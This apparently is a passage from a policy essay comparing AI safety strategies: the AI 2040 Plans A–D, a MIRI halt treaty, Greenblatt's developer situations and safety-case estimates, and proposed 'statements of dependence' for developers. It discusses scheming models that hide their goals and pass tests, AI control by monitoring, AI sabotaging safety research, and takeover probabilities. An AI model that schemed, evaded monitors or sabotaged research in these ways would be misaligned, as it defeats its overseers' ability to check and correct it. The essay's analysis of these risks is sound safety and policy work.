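The agreement could well collapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, or 28% over five years. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

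Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it.

### Plan B: slow down and hold China back

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has a fallback called Plan B in case talks fail and China seems determined to race. The United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and would also try to slow China to gain more time. The methods range from cyberattacks to physical attacks on Chinese AI projects.

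The condition for switching is vague about how long to negotiate and what would prove China's determination. More seriously, the United States could cause the condition to be met. Kokotajlo says that in the project's short story about Plan B, talks fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance. China's leaders might then look determined to race even though they had never received an offer they could check. A better condition would require the United States to offer inspections on equal terms before switching.

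According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the project admits that Plan B carries a high risk of war and that even a well-executed version would be significantly worse than Plan A. It also admits that a government could easily adopt the plan's sabotage without its slowdown. In the story, the president merges the leading American labs into one project under presidential control, and the two countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war.

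Hamamoto also reports Lifland's comparison of the plans. The first three columns of numbers are Lifland's and assume that the country attempts each plan from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that this plan happens |
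|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: slow down and sabotage China | 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

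Sabotage adds very little by these estimates. Plan B does only five points better than C+ at avoiding a takeover, and no better at producing a great future. C+ also allows export controls, so a government could hold China back somewhat without attacking anything. If talks fail, C+ looks like a better fallback than Plan B, unless the extra months matter much more than Lifland thinks.

The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that people who doubt an international stop should compare it with what would happen by default, not with an ideal case in which the United States spends its whole lead on safety. The estimates show why this choice matters, because all five authors consider Plan D the most likely outcome, which puts the default closer to 25% than to 50%.

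### A halt with no plan to race

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains no plan for racing if talks fail. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, potentially for decades.

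The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times that limit. The draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

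The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. The monitoring limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers.

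Scher and colleagues don't include racing as a fallback because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a plan to build one before China does offers no protection, as Tegmark also argued. They expect that an American pause alone would give about six months of extra time, and that a deal between the US and China would give perhaps a couple of years if the two countries did not enforce it elsewhere.

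Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members could impose sanctions on a country that was secretly building superintelligence, and could go as far as disrupting its project. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, but they don't say which to choose. They suggest that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures until countries are willing to sign, but this advice doesn't cover what a developer should do with its next model.

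The disagreement with Lifland depends mostly on how hard alignment is. He estimates a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover with careful development under C+ and a 25% chance with a race, so caution raises the chance by 20 percentage points even without an agreement. If the true figures were 4% and 2%, caution would add only two points, and nearly all the hope would depend on reviving the talks.

In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". According to Hamamoto, the project still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, by which time researchers would have learned less about alignment than if they had studied better models.

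### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research and another co-author of *AI 2040*, had already used the letters A to D in 2025. In *AI 2040* the letters stand for choices a president could make, but Greenblatt used them for situations a developer might face, which differ in how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI and how much time that political will can provide.

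| Situation | Political will | Extra time for safety | What it implies for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A strong international agreement | About ten years | Advance slowly, accept inspection and invest heavily in safety |
| Plan B | The US government makes lead time a top national security priority | One to three years | Work with the government on security and use the time for alignment |
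| Plan C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead, but the government does little | Two to nine months | Save the lead for the most dangerous stage, then spend it on safety |
| Plan D | The leading company is mostly unwilling, but perhaps 10 to 30 of its staff take the risk seriously | Almost none | Use safety measures that cost the company little, and collect evidence of danger |

A developer can't choose between A and B on its own, but its leaders largely determine whether the world gets C or D. Greenblatt thinks this choice makes a big difference. *AI 2040* has similar Plans C and D, and Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at about 20% under its Plan C and 45% under its Plan D. Kokotajlo's estimates are about 70% and 90%. The two sets of estimates rest on slightly different assumptions, but both men think a leading company could lower the risk by at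 least 20 percentage points without help from a government.

Most of what developers have published about coordination, including Amodei's proposals for legislation, prepares for situations like A and B. There is much less about C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen for a responsible company in C, which they call a very rough draft. A company could write a better one for itself, since it knows its own models, staff and computing power.

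### Why companies are unlikely to prove their models safe

A developer might try to avoid these choices by promising not to build a dangerous model until it can prove the model is safe, but Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that companies probably won't be able to produce that proof in time.

He was writing about safety cases strong enough to show that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would produce one for the first AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, if they build that AI within four years.

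One obstacle is theft. Greenblatt thinks a strong safety case would very likely require SL5 security, which no company has.

Another is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals and behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. Tests of behaviour can't easily rule this out, because a schemer would try to pass them. Greenblatt thought favourable evidence could lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%, but he put the chance of getting such evidence at only about 15%. Even at 3%, the company would have to make the risk about 12 times smaller to reach 0.25%.

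The company might reduce the risk through AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to keep a model from causing a disaster even if it tries to. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control could not reduce the risk tenfold without placing too great a burden on the company. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction is 15% × 60%, or 9%. Even then the risk would be 0.3%, slightly over the limit. Other routes are possible, such as a breakthrough in reading models' internal workings, but he considered them unlikely to arrive soon enough.

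AI could also speed up the safety research. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, it would add the equivalent of six years of work, but about five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold. The company would first need to show that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

He expected companies to go ahead anyway, because pausing long enough to finish a strong safety case would leave them unable to compete. He thought leaders probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, though some might if they believed the risk was above 50%.

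His argument is a problem for any fallback that depends on safety cases. OpenAI now prepares them before major training runs, which is useful, but a company can prepare a weak one and proceed. If a government required strong ones, the requirement could amount to a halt of many years. Lifland, disagreeing with Amodei on a related point, would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities.

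### What a developer can do alone

If talks have failed, no law is coming and at least one careless rival is close behind, a developer still has several options and can combine most of them.

| Action | Main cost | What it achieves | Has a company promised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Its place at the frontier and much of its income | Removes its own share of the risk, and may warn others | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI promises to halt work on Critical models until it has specified safeguards |
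| Slow within its lead | Some or all of the lead | Weeks or months of extra safety work | Anthropic, if it has clear evidence of a significant lead |
| Continue and declare the risk | Trouble with customers, investors and regulators | Gives governments a reason to act | Only in part. Anthropic must explain itself in a Risk Report in some cases |
| Put more resources into safety | Slower progress on capabilities | More safety work in whatever time is left | No current promise of a minimum share |
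| Merge with or assist another project | Its independence, and possibly an antitrust case | One fewer competitor | OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, for a careful rival close to success |

#### Stopping

In the earlier example, five developers each pose a 1% risk, so if one stops and the others carry on as before, total risk falls by about one percentage point. Greenblatt argues that a company notably more responsible than its rivals can do more good by continuing, because it can use its powerful models to reduce the danger the others pose.

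Every company can make this argument about itself, and Greenblatt expects the less responsible ones to do so. A company that relies on it should therefore say how it will use its models to lower its rivals' risk, other than by staying in the lead, and later report whether it did. For example, it could publish safety methods that its competitors adopt.

#### Slowing within its lead

How a company slows down matters as much as how long it slows down for. Lifland's team estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout. In the team's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes a delay of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate for the postponement is slightly too low, but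 a company with a short lead would still do better to restrict what its best models work on than to postpone a single training run.

#### Declaring the risk

METR originally advised developers who continued past the point of safety to say so publicly. Disclosure is the only option in the table intended mainly to bring about the missing cooperation. It also requires less sacrifice than stopping, and a company can do it while slowing down.

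A company's warning to governments would have to say that its own next model is not acceptably safe, that the company is building it anyway because of its rivals, and which rule would make it stop. A general warning is not enough. Scher and colleagues note that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, but governments can interpret that as a statement about AI in general. No frontier developer has promised to give the more specific warning.

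#### Spending more on safety

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. It later disbanded the team. Anthropic has recently been moving staff to safety and security work, but has not promised to keep a minimum share of its staff there. A minimum would be one of the easier promises for outsiders to check, provided an evaluator confirmed that the work was safety research.

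#### Joining another project

OpenAI's charter is still the only example of this kind of promise, and it is unclear whether it binds the company now. A developer could also offer smaller forms of help, such as lending safety researchers to whichever project is ahead. This would make sense for a company that had fallen too far behind to influence the leader by competing. But it would strengthen the leader, so the company would need to be confident that the leader was careful.

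### Anthropic's promise to stop

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The promise is in brackets in a sentence that begins by calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It has several gaps as a fallback plan.

The condition in Anthropic's promise concerns whether safe AI is possible at all, which is a much easier test to pass than whether Anthropic can build it safely in the time available. Someone could believe that researchers will solve alignment within 20 years and also that a company building superintelligence in 2028 will probably lose control of it. That person still believes AI can be built safely, so on a literal reading the promise would not apply.

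Amodei also doesn't say who "we" are. The judgement could be his, the board's, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's or the research staff's, and they might disagree. All of them would be under pressure to stay optimistic, as Karnofsky was under the old policy, and admitting that safe AI is impossible would harm the company far more than admitting that one model had crossed a threshold.

Amodei's view of the risk makes it even harder to say what evidence would justify stopping. He argues that AI does not have a fixed chance of causing disaster, because developers' choices affect the risk, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is reasonable, but it means that any failure could be a sign that Anthropic should choose differently rather than stop, since there is always another alignment method to try.

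On its alignment science blog, Anthropic outlines a procedure in which researchers audit a model during training, go back when they find signs of misalignment, and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they are to "change plans" and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. The outline does not mention stopping development, but such an explanation is the kind of evidence that could trigger Amodei's promise.

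Anthropic could make the promise usable by naming the people who would decide and asking its embedded evaluators to publish their own opinion on the same question. It could also replace the question of whether safe AI is possible with a more practical one, such as whether it expects its next generation of models to carry more than a stated level of risk. Greenblatt suggested in 2025 that a company that really meant to pause could also explain its policy clearly, at least to its employees, and ask them to hold it to that policy. No company had done so, which he took as some evidence that none would pause.

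### Whether a published fallback makes cooperation less likely

If a developer announces that it will continue development even if talks fail, rivals may conclude that it doesn't expect the talks to succeed. The developer may also try less hard to make them succeed, since it has a comfortable alternative. On this view, the developer should keep its fallback plan secret or not have one.

The two games from the section on leaders' promises show that this objection is only partly right. Suppose company A offers company B an enforceable agreement to slow down. The table gives B's payoff from each outcome.

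| | B accepts | B refuses and A continues | B refuses and A stops anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, B accepts an agreement if it knows that A will otherwise continue, and refuses if it knows that A will stop anyway. In the assurance game, B accepts in both cases, but loses more by refusing if A will continue. If A announces that it will continue without an agreement, it can therefore make an agreement more attractive to B, and an unconditional stop is the worst fallback to announce for bargaining purposes.

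The objection is stronger where nobody can enforce an agreement and each company has to guess what the others will do. In the assurance game, suppose B thinks there is a 55% chance that A will slow down, and a detailed plan for continuing lowers that estimate to 45%. B needs a 50% chance to slow down itself, so it will race, even though both companies would have preferred to slow down together.

A fallback that includes sabotage is riskier. If Washington published a detailed Plan B while negotiating Plan A, Beijing could suspect that the talks were meant to gain time for an attack. The pause that Lifland wants before the talks would partly address this suspicion, because it would be better evidence of American intentions than a document. A single company could give similar evidence on a smaller scale by slowing down for a fixed period while it made its offer.

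Secrecy also misleads people who are not rivals. Greenblatt observed in 2025 that some people seemed to think Anthropic was worth supporting because it would pause until it had a strong safety case. He thought it probably wouldn't, and advised them to reconsider. Job seekers, investors, and officials deciding whether a law is urgent can make the same mistake, and a government that expects a company to stop voluntarily has less reason to prepare to force it to.

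Competitors are the least likely to be fooled by a secret fallback plan, because they already assume that a frontier developer will continue development. Hiding the plan therefore gains the developer little bargaining power, and it deprives the developer's staff and government of information they need.

A developer can publish a fallback plan without revealing the size of its lead or the details of its security. The plan can cover what the developer will offer its rivals, how long it will wait for an answer and what it will do if they refuse. Karnofsky's private document on when Anthropic should pause could be a starting point. He could publish it as his current expectations, without committing to them, and explain any later changes.

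## How the plans compare, and what a credible statement of dependence contains

Developers have already published many parts of a statement of dependence, but in separate documents. Anthropic explains its collective action problem in its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Amodei sets out the democratic lead in essays on his website. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as collective action by the leading developers, combined with government measures that change companies' incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats rivals mainly as a possible reason to relax safeguards.

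### The assumptions side by side

Anthropic assumes that if it shows a responsible practice works, competition for staff and customers will lead other companies to copy it, even without an agreement or law. Amodei calls this the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

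Amodei accepts that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view spreading them does little to justify a faster race.

The table puts this assumption beside those examined earlier.

| Outside assumption | Stated or silent? | Evidence for it | Is the developer working on it? | Fallback |
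|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers meet Anthropic's industry-wide standards | Stated in its policy | Weak. Many have safety plans, but at least six refer to risk relative to competitors | Yes, through lobbying, campaign money and published research | Carry out its own, weaker plans |
| Rivals copy good practices (Anthropic) | Stated in Amodei's essay | Some. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months | Yes | None given |
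| OpenAI can tell how well a rival protects its models | Silent | Weak, since companies keep some safeguards secret | Little public sign of it | Under its formal clause, keep its usual safeguards |
| The whole field adopts strong security (Google) | Stated | Weak. Anthropic recommends a similar level but doesn't promise it | It recommends the level publicly | May accept security that only matches similar models |
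| Leading developers slow down together (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Stated | Mixed. Their leaders support it but have agreed on no limits | Yes, by admitting evaluators and publishing data | Keep developing, with short delays of their own |
| Congress regulates every frontier developer (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Stated | Mixed. Members have made three major proposals, none of them law | Anthropic mostly is. OpenAI's record is mixed | Voluntary measures |
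| A government helps to stop theft by leading states | Mostly silent | Little public sign of it | Anthropic funds experimental security projects | Continue with the security they have |
| Democracies keep a long enough lead (Anthropic) | Stated | Weak. Most estimates are four to nine months | Yes, by supporting export controls | None for a lead that proves too short |

No developer has given a probability for any of these assumptions. Anthropic comes closest by calling a race with careless rivals likely enough to prepare for. Outsiders have been more specific in *AI 2040*, which estimates how likely its own Plan A is and how likely the agreement is to break down, and describes what to do if it does.

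In most rows, the developer continues with less protection if the assumption fails. OpenAI's formal clause is an exception, because OpenAI must keep its normal safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's Appendix A has the opposite default, with no duty to delay unless the company has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. A doubtful assumption does much less harm if the stricter rule applies when it's unclear whether the assumption holds.

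The developers also differ in how much they do to make their assumptions come true. Anthropic has the longest record, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of research. OpenAI started later. Altman has presented three pacing proposals to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicts that the company will learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. Google has published less about its efforts to get other developers to follow.

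### What each entry should contain

For each assumption, a developer should say who must do what, and by when, how likely this is, what would show that it isn't happening, and what the developer will do then. The cases show what goes wrong when one of these is missing.

The entry should name the actors or give a rule for identifying them, which Anthropic's June phrase "at or near the frontier" doesn't do. It should be just as specific about the action, because "collective action" could mean a shared waiting period, a limit on training or a monthly phone call.

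A date matters because help can come too late. The SAFE AI Act might not take full effect until 2029, so a plan that depends on a regulator in 2027 can't rely on the Act even if Congress passes it.

A developer should choose in advance a sign of failure that outsiders can see. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition has a date, but only Anthropic can tell whether it is satisfied, and his promise to stop has the same problem.

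If cooperation fails, the developer's response has to be something it can afford and can do without that cooperation. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" doesn't meet this standard. The first version of Anthropic's policy was better because the company promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

Anthropic already writes something close to this about its own work. It set a goal of beating its bug bounty participants, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and said how it would judge success. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because it had a technical path in mind but research is hard to predict. It later published the result. Anthropic could use the same format for what it needs from others, replacing "moderate" with a number and adding how it would respond if those needs weren't met.

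### A specimen entry

Larkfield AI is an invented company with four close rivals. One entry in its statement of dependence might read:

| Part | Larkfield's entry, 4 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The four other developers whose best models are within six months of ours |
| Action needed | Each waits 60 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and admits evaluators who can check |
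| Date | 30 June 2027, when we expect to finish training our next model |
| Probability | 30%, with a plausible range of 20% to 40% |
| What we are doing | We admitted evaluators in November and have asked the Justice Department to review a draft agreement |
| Sign of failure | Fewer than two of the four have agreed by 31 March, or any of them has refused publicly |
| Response | We will announce the failure within 14 days, wait 30 days ourselves, spend at least 20% of our computing power on safety research, and lower no safeguard. If we find that the next model is not acceptably safe, we will tell the government so before we train it further |

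Larkfield would learn of the failure three months before it needed the cooperation, so it would have time to prepare. Its evaluators could check the waiting period and the 20% share. The entry does not reveal how Larkfield trains its models or how large its lead is.

The response is still a compromise, since Larkfield would wait 30 days instead of the 60 it thinks everyone should wait. Readers can see how much caution it gives up when its rivals refuse and argue that it should give up less.

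### Why the fallback can matter more than the main plan

Suppose Larkfield's plan also needs a law that lets a regulator block dangerous training runs, which Larkfield thinks is 40% likely, and evaluators who can reliably detect cheating, which it thinks is 70% likely. If the three events are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 8.4%.

Success here means the world gets through the next few years without an AI catastrophe. Larkfield thinks this is 95% likely if all three events happen and 60% likely if they don't. The overall chance is then 0.084 × 95% + 0.916 × 60%, or about 63%. So the possibility of all three events happening adds only about three percentage points to the 60% chance without them.

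If a better fallback raised the 60% to 75%, the overall chance would become 0.084 × 95% + 0.916 × 75%, or about 77%, a gain of almost 14 points. To gain as much through coordination, Larkfield would have to raise the chance that all three events happen from 8.4% to about 48%. The fallback matters more because Larkfield would need it more than nine times out of ten.

A plan with fewer conditions would also help, but less. If Larkfield's plan no longer needed the law, the chance that the other two events both happen would be 21%, and the overall chance of success with the original fallback would be 67%.

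The three events probably aren't independent. A frightening accident could make rivals more willing to agree, Congress more willing to legislate and companies more willing to admit evaluators. But companies might stop negotiating if they expected a law to settle the matter. The table keeps each event's chance fixed, at 30%, 40% and 70%, and changes only how the events are related.

| Relationship between the events | Chance of all three | Success with the original fallback | Success with the better fallback |
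|---|---|---|---|
| All three never happen together | 0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Independent | 8.4% | 62.9% | 76.7% |
| Each makes the next more likely (30%, then 70%, then 90%) | 18.9% | 66.6% | 78.8% |
| As closely linked as possible | 30% | 70.5% | 81.0% |

The chance that all three events happen can't exceed 30%, the probability of the least likely one. At 30%, coordination and the better fallback are each worth 10.5 points. In every other row, the better fallback is worth more than coordination.

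This result holds only if a good fallback exists. The MIRI staff who drafted the treaty described earlier would say none does. If success without coordination were only 10% likely, and the best fallback raised that to 12%, the fallback would add less than two points, while an 8.4% chance of coordination would add seven. Larkfield should then spend most of its effort on coordination, however unlikely it looked. A developer therefore has to publish its estimate of the chance of success without coordination, along with its estimates of the events, so that readers can tell whether it is working on the right thing.

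### How outsiders grade the plans

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the race models described earlier. They looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

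| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect missing information. The institute also isn't neutral about a pause, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for one.

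The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and quotes reviewers who think this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected to the kind of dependence that Anthropic now states openly, and the institute advises Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. GovAI, by contrast, preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly.

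Three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, defer to government guidance on existential safety. The institute's reviewers call this "complete passivity". The same criticism would apply to a Western developer that listed regulation as an assumption but did not say what it would do if regulation failed.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, three MIRI writers speaking for themselves, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compared five companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and oil. They asked whether each framework led the company to estimate the chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance of having no adequate safeguard for it, and the risk left after every available safeguard. They found that none of the five provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

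The criticism is based on versions of the plans from March 2025 or earlier, and some of it is out of date. Anthropic now has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but version 3.4 of its policy still doesn't require it to quantify either.

Their comparison with the oil industry applies well to outside assumptions. Oil companies often call a risk "known" only if they have formally documented it and managers have either accepted it or planned for it. Otherwise they call it "unknown", even if someone in the company was aware of it. By that definition, the need for government help against theft is an unknown risk in most safety plans, although the people who run the companies' security surely know about it.

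### What the law requires

Neither California, New York nor the European Union requires developers to publish a list of what they assume about others.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risk from using models internally. The required topics do not include rivals or governments. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it would have to explain adding an escape clause, but it might not have to explain using one that was already there.

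SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that promised strong protection while privately counting on help it didn't expect to get might break this rule, though that is a guess about how a court would read the law. A company that said nothing about the help would be harder to catch than one that denied needing it.

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, appears to have the same gap.

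The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to filling this gap. Signatories describe whether and by what process outside actors, such as governments, influence their decisions to go ahead with a model. They also estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk and give the assumptions behind those estimates. But a company could do both fully without saying that its plan fails unless its rivals slow down.

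GovAI says companies' own frameworks provided a foundation for all three sets of rules. If a few developers began publishing statements of dependence, legislators might well copy those too. They would need to add only one requirement, that each framework list the outside conditions without which the developer doesn't expect its safeguards to be adequate.

The law also affects where a developer should put the statement. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond it. An assumption that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to delete than one that also appears in those documents. OpenAI has a good opportunity to add a statement, because it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

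### Whether disclosure supplies excuses

A company that lists its rivals' restraint as an assumption can point to the list when it drops a safeguard. It can say that it warned everyone and that its rivals didn't cooperate.

But companies can use that excuse already. When Anthropic cited a collective action problem and replaced its pause commitment, it had published no probability, date or sign of failure for its rivals' conduct. With a dated entry, a company could use the excuse only if the sign it had named in advance appeared, and it would then have to do what it had promised.

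This reply works only if the response is specific and keeps some protection in place. If Larkfield had written "we will review our safeguards", its entry would be little more than advance permission to weaken them. Somebody also has to check whether the company updated each entry on time and carried out the response. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and a review like that could cover both.

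### Whether the probabilities would be invented

Nobody has good statistics on how often AI companies agree to slow down or how often Congress passes laws about them, so Larkfield's 30% would be a judgement. Reporting it to a decimal place would wrongly suggest that it had been measured.

Collman and colleagues answer that people would dispute the numbers, and that this is largely the purpose of publishing them. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop. If a developer can't defend an estimate, it should give a wide range instead of leaving the estimate out.

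Rough numbers can also be good enough for the decision. If each of Larkfield's three estimates is off by up to 10 points, the chance of all three events is between 3.6% and 16%, and the overall chance of success with the original fallback is between 61% and 66%. Across that whole range, the better fallback is worth more than coordination. The company's estimates of 60% and 75% matter much more, and are probably the hardest to defend.

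Readers can also check a company's judgement over time. If it gives ten outside events a 70% chance each and only three happen, readers have reason to trust its next 70% estimate less. A single forecast can't provide that evidence, and some of the events matter only once.

### Whether candour punishes the honest

This objection has the best evidence behind it. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing slowing to about 50 km/h. When Amodei published figures in November, including the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 km/h was closer. Amodei had promised more than before, but Häggström judged him more harshly because the figures showed how little he was promising. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, likened Altman's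 call for limits to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

Häggström's reaction partly supports disclosure, since a small promise should get less credit than a large one. The penalties so far look mild. Between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and explained its dependence on rivals. Its overall grade stayed at C+, and it got the highest grade for safety frameworks.

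A company that put the chance of its main plan working at 8.4% would risk more than bad reviews, because plaintiffs, regulators and competitors' sales teams could use the number against it. Collman and colleagues think companies are already under strong pressure to avoid honest estimates of their total risk, and the same pressure would discourage a voluntary statement of dependence.

The best remedy would be a law requiring every frontier developer to publish the same kind of entry. Customers could then compare one company's 8% with another's, and no company would gain by keeping quiet. Until such a law exists, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could ask for its estimates and report publicly whether it had any.
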